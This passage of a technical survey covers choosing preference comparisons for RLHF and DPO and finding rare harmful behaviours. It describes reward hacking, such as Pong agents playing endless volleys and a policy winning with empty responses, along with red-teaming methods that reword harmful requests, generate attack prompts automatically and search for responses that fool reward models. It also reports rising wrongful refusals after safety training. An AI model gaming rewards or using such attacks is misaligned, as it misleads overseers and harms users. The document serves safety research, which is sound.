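Other rules use the language model's own probabilities. Entropy measures how unpredictable its responses to a prompt are, and the margin is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for two responses. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-stage rule that combines them. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then selects pairs by the margin, which indicates how certain the policy is about which response is better. Later papers implement the second stage in opposite ways. *CoAct* (2026)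 describes it as choosing the least certain pairs, whereas Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, choose the pairs with the largest margin.

The difference matters because DPO's correction for a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(margin in favour of the winner). If the policy prefers one response by a margin of 3, this factor is 0.05 when the judge agrees and 0.95 when the judge disagrees. Large-margin pairs therefore produce large corrections when the policy is wrong and almost none when it is right. Neither entropy nor margin directly measures whether judgements are missing from the data. For example, a request for a poem has high entropy even if people have already compared many poems.

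All these rules choose among responses the policy has already generated, whereas an exploration bonus changes which responses it generates. In the linear setting, the bonus is √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where x is now the difference between two policies' average features. In the example above, maximising the bonus would produce two policies that differ sharply in detail. The extra term in XPO serves a similar purpose.

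Maximising this bonus over all policies is computationally intractable in general, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomness instead. They draw weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with a wide spread in directions the comparisons cover poorly, and train a policy on the drawn weights. In the example, the weight on detail would vary five times as much as the weight on accuracy. Some policies would therefore be trained as if people valued detail highly, and the next judgements would show whether they do.

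### Games, robots and endless volleys

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a disagreement rule to choose comparisons before RLHF became standard for language models. Its agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. People typically took three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without a hand-written reward function.

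Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. In tests with simulated judgements, this rule gave worse results than random selection on some tasks. They call the rule a crude approximation and suggest that a better one would estimate how valuable each answer would be.

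The timing of the comparisons had a clearer effect. When all the judgements came from the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The early clips came from agents that played badly, so they probably contained little evidence of how good play differs from just keeping the ball in play.

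In the standard version of the method, people made comparisons throughout training, but the number per unit of training time roughly halved each time the agent's total training time doubled. The early comparisons gave the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones could cover behaviour that had not appeared before.

### A tenfold saving in labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested a disagreement rule on a much larger system at Google DeepMind. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on example answers. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human judgements, simulated the human judge. It drew each winner at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its judgements were noisy, as people's are. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and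 other subjects, and each prompt yielded one comparison.

The team compared four algorithms:

1. **Offline RLHF** collects all the comparisons from the initial policy, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy against that reward model.
2. **Periodic RLHF** trains a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons and collects the next ones from the new policy.
3. **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the simulated human compares two of them chosen at random.
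4. **Information-directed exploration** also writes sixteen responses, but sends the simulated human whichever of the 120 possible pairs has the highest variance across 100 reward estimates.

The 100 estimates share the reward model's language-model layers, but each has its own small output networks. In each estimate, one network keeps its random starting values and another learns from the comparisons. The fixed networks differ from one another, so the estimates tend to disagree wherever training on the comparisons hasn't brought them closer.

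Before any training on comparisons, the researchers looked at which pairs the rule would select. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The highest-variance pair of responses was "positive" and "Neutral." The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a judgement could reveal at most a preference about wording. Random selection includes some near-duplicates like these.

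Asghari and colleagues measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated human preferred the trained policy's response to the initial policy's. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration performed as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. They project that with a million comparisons it would perform as well as offline RLHF with a billion.

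The 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. It comes from fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. A billion offline comparisons is 5,000 times the largest number tested. To get from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold. The result is so sensitive because the offline curve is nearly flat, and a small difference in win rate then corresponds to an enormous number of comparisons.

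### Separating fresh data from better selection

The tenfold saving comes from at least two changes. Moving from offline to online RLHF replaces responses from the initial policy with responses from the current one, and mathematical results on on-policy sampling suggest that this alone could bring a large gain. Moving from online RLHF to information-directed exploration changes how pairs are selected. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both changes.

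The comparison between offline and online RLHF doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of fresh data, because the two methods also train their policies differently. The online method scores all sixteen responses to a prompt and trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, while the offline method trains on random pairs. The online method also does this for another 64 prompts whose responses nobody judges.

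Online training also needed a fix to stop performance from collapsing partway through. The policy normally receives a signal of p − ½ for each response, where p is the reward model's probability that the response wins. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so the two signals would otherwise cancel out. The nudge also makes every update slightly favour the responses the policy has just produced. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

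Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of pair selection much better. Both methods use the current policy, sixteen candidates and nearly the same training procedure. Exploration's main reward estimate uses an output network with two hidden layers instead of a linear output, but this more expressive network didn't improve the other algorithms. Training the 100 extra estimates doesn't change the shared layers, so these estimates affect learning only by determining which pair is judged.

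In this case, the extra parameters, which made up well under 5% of the total, reduced the number of judgements needed by showing where judgements were missing.

The main limitation is that the same simulated human supplied the training labels and the final evaluation. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would score well in both training and evaluation. The simulator is much larger than the policy and makes noisy choices, which makes the test harder than Gao and colleagues' set-up with noiseless labels. However, the experiment doesn't show that the same saving would hold with people.

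### When random pairs did as well

Oh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. They used on-policy DPO with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The labels came from several judges, ranging from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. They compared random selection of pairs with the two-stage rule, which selects the highest-entropy prompts first and then the pairs with the largest reward margins.

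The researchers measured each policy's win rate, which is how often the judge preferred its responses to those of its starting point, and its change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, and active selection had the higher rate in 10. Each result is an average over only three runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

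| Model, task and judge | Random pairs: win rate, change in accuracy | Active selection: win rate, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver-7B | 55%, −9.6 points | 76%, +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 79%, −12.4 points | 97%, −0.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85%, +0.5 points | 66%, +0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 55%, +0.1 points | 49%, +0.1 points |
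| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions, DeBERTa | 81%, +1.1 points | 44%, −9.4 points |

The first two rows are the best evidence for active selection. With random pairs, Gemma-2B's accuracy varied widely between runs. The average and spread in the first row are consistent with two runs that barely changed and one that lost about 30 points. Active selection avoided these collapses, and Oh and colleagues suggest it may help steady fragile training. But the last row shows the reverse, and with some other combinations both methods collapsed about equally.

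A policy could have a high win rate and still be unusable. In one run with Gemma-2B and the safety-focused judge Beaver-7B, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all sixteen sampled responses were empty, yet the policy's win rate was above 70%.

Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of collecting and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. That is a large slowdown when a reward model supplies labels almost instantly, but it would matter less with human labellers. If a person took one minute for each of the 64 comparisons in a batch, labelling would take more than an hour, and three more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if the selection rule worked.

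### Why the results conflict

Different baselines explain part of the conflict. The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF, while Oh and colleagues compare active selection with random pairs from the current policy, which already provide fresh data. The closest DeepMind baseline is online RLHF, so only the gap between online RLHF and information-directed exploration is relevant to whether selection helps.

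The rules also use different criteria. Variance across 100 reward estimates is meant to measure what the comparisons have not determined. Selecting for high entropy and then a large margin picks prompts with unpredictable responses, and pairs in which the policy already strongly favours one response. The entropy formula sums over all the tokens in a response without dividing by length, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, so their result isn't evidence against disagreement rules in general.

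The training method probably matters as much. With a separate reward model, developers can use one pair to train the reward model and another to train the policy. Asghari and colleagues' most informative pair might be two mediocre responses, but the policy still learns from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the sixteen. DPO uses each judged pair for both purposes.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) test this explanation in a more controlled way in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 open language models answer about 60,000 prompts, then used nine different rules to select pairs from the same responses. A large language model judged the selected pairs. For each rule, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model once as a reward model and once with DPO, then evaluated the DPO policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

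| Rule | Pair it selects | Average gain after DPO, in points | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are each plausibly the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One plausibly the best and one plausibly the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
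| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting uncertain pairs made DPO perform worse than random selection did, but it did not harm the reward model. The reward model scored 1.9 points higher than with random selection, just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. This fits the idea that uncertain pairs can be useful for learning a reward but poor for training a policy. Pairs with a large expected gap worked much better for DPO. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs.

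Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with large gaps but did not see the same benefit, perhaps because of how the candidate responses were produced. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses that differ in quality, whereas one policy's responses to a prompt tend to be more alike. A large implicit margin between two similar responses may reflect the policy's errors more than a difference people would notice.

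Narrow coverage also made some reward models worse. DeltaQwen uses no judge and always labels the larger model's response as better. It gave the best DPO policy in the table but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to DeltaQwen's dependence on a single model family. Double Thompson sampling had a related problem because it often compared two strong answers, which left the reward model with few examples of weak ones.

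That last result contrasts with *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), in which double Thompson sampling was the best of the methods tested and greatly reduced the number of comparisons required. Asghari and colleagues note that in the earlier work the language model stayed fixed and only the reward model learned. Comparing likely winners makes sense for finding the best available response, but is less suitable when the reward model must also recognise bad ones.

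### Pairs with a clear winner

Disagreement and D-optimal design can both spend judgements on pairs whose winner is no longer in doubt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that avoids this. For each pair, they compute a confidence interval for the reward gap, then select the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

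The value is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either response might still be the better one.

| Estimated reward gap | Confidence interval | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 |

A rule based only on the width of the interval would select the first pair, although its winner is clear. The coin-toss rule would select the third, where people are almost evenly divided but the reward model's estimate is already precise enough to tell which way they lean. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second.

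They prove that this rule can save many comparisons. In one example, there are d pairs, each depending on a separate feature, and the true reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A method that targets the widest interval keeps sampling all d pairs until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons. The new rule stops sampling the easy pairs once their winners are clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 comparisons instead of 10,000.

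Half of those 200 go to a pair on which people split about 52 to 48. A measure of ranking accuracy gives that pair as much weight as any other, but choosing the wrong response there would harm users very little. The size of a gap can also matter when its direction is already known. In the first row of the table, the true gap could be anywhere between 1 and 5. Because a reward gap affects the best policy exponentially, a developer might reasonably want more judgements of that pair. Zhao and Jun leave open how to design a rule that targets the quality of the final policy.

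In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using Anthropic's public comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods requested labels in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The new rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, because it did not consider which comparisons already had a clear winner. The coin-toss rule started slowly but nearly caught up.

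Another experiment used the trained rewards to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The new rule did better than all the alternatives on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation shows how favouring close pairs can reduce coverage. Of 100 pairs with 15 features, 60 had large reward gaps and differed in varied directions, while 40 had small gaps and differed mainly along one shared direction. The coin-toss rule selected the 40 close pairs for judgement, so most directions were left nearly unexplored and the reward model could not confidently rank many of the pairs with large gaps.

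### Choosing prompts and annotators

Asghari and colleagues chose which responses to compare, but not which prompts to use. Some prompts rarely produce responses worth comparing. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sampling several responses to a prompt, using a single reward model to predict the probability that one response beats the other in each pair, and calculating the variance of those probabilities. Its example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", since nearly all the answers are equivalent. A question about how to hack a computer has high variance because some responses help and others refuse.

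This variance measures how much a single reward model's scores differ between responses. It can be high even when there is no uncertainty about those scores, so it is different from the variance that disagreement rules use. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so prompts whose responses are nearly equivalent can't change the policy much.

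On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on the 10% of prompts whose responses had the highest variance in reward model scores produced a better policy than training on the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this test as human, but UltraFeedback is a dataset of AI feedback. Selecting prompts by variance requires a reward model before collection begins, and it will skip a prompt if that model wrongly gives all the responses similar scores.

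Developers can choose annotators as well. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that select both a conversation and the person whose expertise makes their judgement of it most informative. This could matter for medical or legal answers, where a non-expert's judgement of the most uncertain pair may be little better than a guess.

### What average win rates miss

These experiments measure average quality, which is a poor way to detect behaviours that a policy shows only rarely. If 1% of a policy's responses became harmful and the judge rejected every one, the policy's average win rate would fall by at most 1 percentage point. That is about the same size as the standard error of the average with 1,000 test prompts and preference probabilities that typically vary by 0.3 between prompts.

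The DeepMind evaluation is even less likely to reveal rare responses, because the policy always chose the most probable next token. A response that appears once in 10,000 random samples would usually not appear in this evaluation. During data collection, the policy sampled each token from the five most probable, which ruled out some unusual responses.

Choosing well among sixteen candidates per prompt has a limited benefit, because a rule can only choose from responses the policy wrote. Suppose a type of response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the policy's samples. Over 20,000 prompts, the policy would write about 32 such responses. If the simulated human compared two random candidates per prompt, it would see about four of them. A perfect rule would show it all 32, eight times as many.

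The disagreement rule would approach that limit only if the reward estimates disagreed about these responses, but all 100 share the same language-model layers. To get people to judge such responses, researchers need a different source of candidates, such as an exploration bonus or a search for a particular failure.

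## Finding and labelling rare behaviours

A team that collects 300,000 random comparisons sees 600,000 responses. If a behaviour appears once in a million responses, the team has about a 45% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^600,000). For a 95% chance, the team would need about three million responses. A deployed system that writes a billion responses a day would produce the behaviour about a thousand times a day.

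Finding no examples of a behaviour is only weak evidence that it is absent. If n random responses contain none, its frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 600,000 responses, this limit is 1 in 200,000, which would mean 5,000 cases a day for a model producing a billion responses daily. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the frequency observed in such a sample is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Even when an example is found, a single judgement of it doesn't teach a reward model much, because the judgement may be mistaken. Collecting 100 judgements of a one-in-a-million behaviour would take about 50 million random comparisons.

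Even models trained to refuse harmful requests can answer many of them harmfully if each request is repeated enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five such models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When its tokens were sampled at random and each request was repeated 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Mistakes by the AI judge that labelled the responses may have inflated the 74% figure. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were safe.

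### How optimisation makes a rare behaviour common

Suppose a behaviour makes up a share f of a policy's responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores it above all other responses. Best-of-N then selects it whenever it appears among the N responses, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| Responses per prompt | Behaviour at 1 in 10,000 | Behaviour at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
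| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 8,192 | 56% | 0.8% |

Best-of-N can multiply a behaviour's frequency by at most N, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million behaviour by 5 units and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5, the best policy produces it about 2% of the time.

Amplification also depends on how the behaviour is spread across prompts. If it makes up 1% of responses to 1% of prompts and never appears elsewhere, its average frequency is again 1 in 10,000. Best-of-8,192 then selects it for nearly all of those prompts, but they are only 1% of all prompts.

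### Why uncertain pairs are not enough

Even with sixteen candidate responses to each of 20,000 prompts, a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 27% chance of appearing. If it does appear, an acquisition rule may still not select it for labelling if the model is confidently wrong about it. Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested this in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* with a classifier that had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of online comments. The classifier started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. After it received 1,000 more labels, they counted how much hate speech against other groups it recognised in new comments.

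With labels for randomly selected comments, the model recognised 17%. When it requested labels for the comments it was least certain about, it recognised only 2%, because it confidently treated hatred of other groups as harmless and so rarely requested labels for it. The best rule, discriminative active learning, reached 55%. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then requests labels for the unlabelled comments least like the labelled ones.

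Selecting unfamiliar cases only partly solves the problem. Another rule that favours comments far from the labelled ones reached only 16%, and under every rule, more than four-fifths of the comments the classifiers flagged were not hateful. On an easier task with news articles, nearly every rule recovered the missing topic. The comment collection contained 240 hateful comments about the missing groups from the start, whereas a policy's samples may contain no examples of a rare behaviour. In that case, developers have to make the behaviour more frequent before asking for judgements.

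### Prompts chosen by category of risk

A behaviour may be rare overall because only a few kinds of prompt bring it out. If it appears in 1% of responses to one prompt in 10,000, its overall frequency is one in a million, but 300 responses to the right prompts have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Developers can therefore list the kinds of failure they worry about, write prompts for each, sample several responses to every prompt, and have people compare them.

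As a baseline, *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of this kind, PKU-SafeRLHF, to retrain a 4-billion-parameter reward model and then a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The dataset's 10,800 comparisons cover a wide range of harms. The policy's share of safe responses rose from 75% to 88% on HarmBench and from 79% to 94% on StrongREJECT, both benchmarks of harmful requests.

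A list of categories leaves out failures that nobody thought of, and a few prompts per category may miss the wording that triggers a failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. Choosing the worst rewording exaggerates the typical effect, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

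### Red-teaming by people

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* to improve a classifier that blocked story continuations in which a character is injured. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but were labelled safe by the classifier. The team added these passages to the training data, retrained the classifier, and asked for more. They also used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful passages, and later gave contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

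This training roughly doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers kept the training set at 166,210 passages by removing ordinary ones as they added adversarial ones, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not their number.

A random test could not have detected this improvement. Of 100,033 random passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Yet contractors could still find a failure in the final version in less than half an hour. If failures take twice as long to find, they aren't necessarily half as common.

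This method finds only the failures that people can think of and have time to look for. Finding a thousand failures at 26 minutes each takes about 430 hours. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story that only implied an earlier death. The researchers used different strategies and still found explicit injuries that the classifier missed. The experiment trained a classifier on single passages, so it doesn't measure how much the same work would improve a reward model trained on comparisons.

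### Red-teaming by models

Language models can write test prompts much faster than people can. In the main experiment by Liang and colleagues, one model combined a topic, a persona, a goal and a style of argument into a prompt, and wrote a harmful and a safe response to it. The system checked whether the policy answered harmfully and whether the reward model overrated harmful responses. Combinations that exposed failures became more likely to appear in later prompts.

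The team took pairs that the reward model had misjudged, labelled the safe response as the winner, and added them to the model's training data. They retrained the reward model and then trained the policy against it. With 4,000 generated examples, 95% of responses on HarmBench were safe, compared with 88% for the larger general dataset. Selecting combinations uniformly instead of favouring successful ones also gave 88%.

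Improving the reward model seems to have mattered, in addition to finding the prompts. The policy reached 86% on HarmBench with 3,000 successful prompts and the original reward model, but 91% with 2,000 examples and a retrained reward model.

The system found failures in 63.5% of attempts before this training and in 4.3% afterwards. Both figures come from the same kind of search, so the fall does not show that other kinds of failure became equally rare. The list of topics and strategies covers only single-turn text conversations, not tool use or long conversations. The training can also make a policy refuse too much. When Liang and colleagues left examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous out of the training data, wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19% on a test of such requests.

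A search can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made red-teaming models more successful, but that their successful prompts were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Rewarding variety helped in some runs and made training collapse in others.

### Searching for responses that a reward model misjudges

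Instead of looking for prompts that bring out bad responses, developers can search directly for bad responses with high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this in four steps:

1. They train a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores very low.
2. They keep responses that score above the policy's usual level on the target model and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
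3. They pair each with an ordinary response to the same prompt and mark the ordinary response as the winner.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, retrain the reward model, and search again.

After two rounds, the search no longer found successful examples. Reinforcement learning could then run for two to three times as many steps before quality began to fall, but peak quality improved only slightly.

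The same search also found errors that people easily recognise in much larger reward models. Human judges confirmed the error in 100% of the pairs found for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter one and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one, judging about 50 pairs for each. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. The models also differ in training data and design, so the percentages don't measure the effect of size.

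The experiment also shows why a policy's ordinary samples are a poor place to look. In a version with a gold reward model, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary samples (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the responses that the search produced.

The search misses responses that both reward models overrate. It can also keep finding the same kind of error. Bukharin and colleagues suggest this is why adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse. Training with two rounds of search took about three times the usual compute.

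A reward model can also underrate a good response. Best-of-N will not reveal this error, because it never selects the response, and reinforcement learning makes the response even rarer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a way to search for both kinds of error. They search for underrated responses by using a policy trained to write good ones and choosing, at each step, a likely next token that lowers the reward model's score. They search for overrated ones by using a policy trained on reversed preferences and choosing tokens that raise the score.

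They applied this search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, and added about 4,250 new pairs to the existing 42,537. The retrained reward model was generally less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelling. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, or three pairs out of 512. The method assumes that the search doesn't change a response's quality when it changes the wording, and people would need to check that assumption.

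### Edited pairs that differ in one behaviour

Developers who suspect a particular behaviour can insert it into existing responses. A thousand edited pairs provide as many examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour as 500 million random comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model improve a rejected answer or worsen a chosen one in a single respect, such as accuracy, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. It also adds pairs labelled as ties, whose answers differ in presentation but don't address the prompt. The loss on a tie is lowest when both answers get the same score, so these pairs discourage the reward model from rewarding presentation alone.

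Edited pairs can also test a reward model. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write responses to 1,000 prompts with and without a keyword such as "AI". One reward model, which averages several models' parameters to resist exploitation, scored the response containing "AI" higher in 96.8% of pairs. Four others more often gave the higher score to the response without it.

However, when those four models scored a policy's own samples for best-of-N, responses with the keyword scored higher on average. These responses probably also differed in other ways that raised their scores. Edited pairs remove those differences, so they can miss a behaviour that gains reward because it accompanies something else.

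Developers also need to know which behaviour to edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly automates this step. Its method used 50 scored pairs to generate possible reasons for a reward model's preferences, then tested them with edited responses. This produced six suspected biases, including padding and prestigious-sounding language. Training on examples of these biases improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks. But a sample of 50 pairs is likely to reveal only common biases.

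### Incidents from use

Real use produces far more responses than any test. Developers can collect responses that users complain about or automated monitors flag, and have reviewers confirm the problems. They can then sample new responses to the same prompts for people to compare.

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour and wrongly flags 0.1% of other responses. Out of a billion responses, it flags 990 real cases and raises about a million false alarms. Reviewers who read 2,000 flagged responses find about two real cases. That is about a thousand times as many as they would expect to find in a random sample of the same size, but they still spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

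Incidents are useful because they come from real prompts, but developers learn of them only after the harm has happened. If a bad answer looks good to the user and passes the monitors, developers won't find it this way.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict incidents from a starting sample of prompts, and suggest taking that sample from past prompts or a small trial release. They estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the rare behaviour, including prompts that have not yet done so. They then fit a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the number of prompts, using the ten highest values of p, and extend the line to a larger number of prompts.

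For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the log of this chance by two-thirds. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, to save computation. A smaller test sampled whole responses and used the method to predict whether the worst prompt would produce the behaviour more than half the time. These predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

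These forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the sample, so they may fail when users find new applications or attackers adapt. They also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. A forecast can justify looking harder for a failure, but it does not produce the responses that people need to compare.

### Weighting cases to estimate frequency

All these methods deliberately make a behaviour more common than it is in real use. To estimate its true frequency, researchers must weight each case back. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model that they have altered to misbehave more often, then calculate

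estimated frequency = average of [h × p(response) / q(response)]

Here h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered model. This technique is called importance sampling.

Suppose the altered model gives 125 harmful responses out of 500, and each was 0.0004 times as likely under the original model. Harmful responses make up 25% of this sample, but weighting each by 0.0004 gives an estimated frequency for the original model of 125 × 0.0004/500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 responses from the original model would give only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one. In Angell and colleagues' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match estimates from direct sampling.

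The altered model must be able to produce every kind of harmful response that the original can, or the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the rare behaviour.

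Most red-teaming results can't be weighted back in this way because nobody knows how often real users would write the prompts that a red-teamer invents. The 63.5% failure rate in Liang and colleagues' search therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate in use. Silcock and Löwe note that standard corrections require every item to have had a known, positive chance of selection, which a keyword search doesn't provide.

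### Why training needs no such weights

Reweighting the comparisons to match natural frequencies would defeat the purpose of collecting rare cases for training. If a one-in-a-million behaviour made up 10% of the comparisons and training restored its natural weight, those comparisons would have almost no effect on the reward model.

Oversampling doesn't bias the learned preference, because a comparison records which of two responses is better, not how often they occur. If people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 95% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whether such pairs make up a millionth of the data or a tenth. But for a classifier of single responses, making harmful examples five times as common multiplies the estimated odds of harm by five. Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious examples up to five times in training, then chose the classifier's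 threshold separately.

If the reward model can't represent all the preferences at once, training it on too many rare cases can make it worse on ordinary ones. Selecting comparisons by which response won also distorts the preference. Suppose people prefer a tactful response to a blunt one 70% of the time and the reward model predicts this correctly. If a team keeps only judgements that go against the response the reward model scores higher, the blunt response wins every remaining comparison.

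### Whether people can judge the cases once found

Searches for a reward model's mistakes tend to collect labelling mistakes too. Suppose the reward model is right about 98% of pairs and annotators about 96%, with independent errors. They disagree on 5.8% of pairs, and the annotator is wrong in two-thirds of those cases. If we keep only pairs on which two independent annotators both contradict the reward model, the annotators are right about 92% of the time. Such checks become more important as reward models improve, because wrong labels make up a growing share of the apparent failures.

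Annotators can easily recognise some failures, such as gibberish. Liang and colleagues asked three security researchers to check 100 responses for obvious harm. The three researchers agreed with the AI judge on every response it had labelled safe and on 96% of those it had labelled unsafe. But many of the failures remaining after training were ambiguous, with no clear line between a helpful answer and a harmful one. Collecting more judgements of such cases can show how people are divided, but it can't produce a single right answer.

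Other behaviours require expertise to label. A person without training in chemistry can see that a model has given instructions for making a dangerous substance, but not whether they would work. Jones and colleagues avoided the need for expertise by checking for a keyword specific to each substance, which makes testing easy but doesn't establish that an answer is usable.

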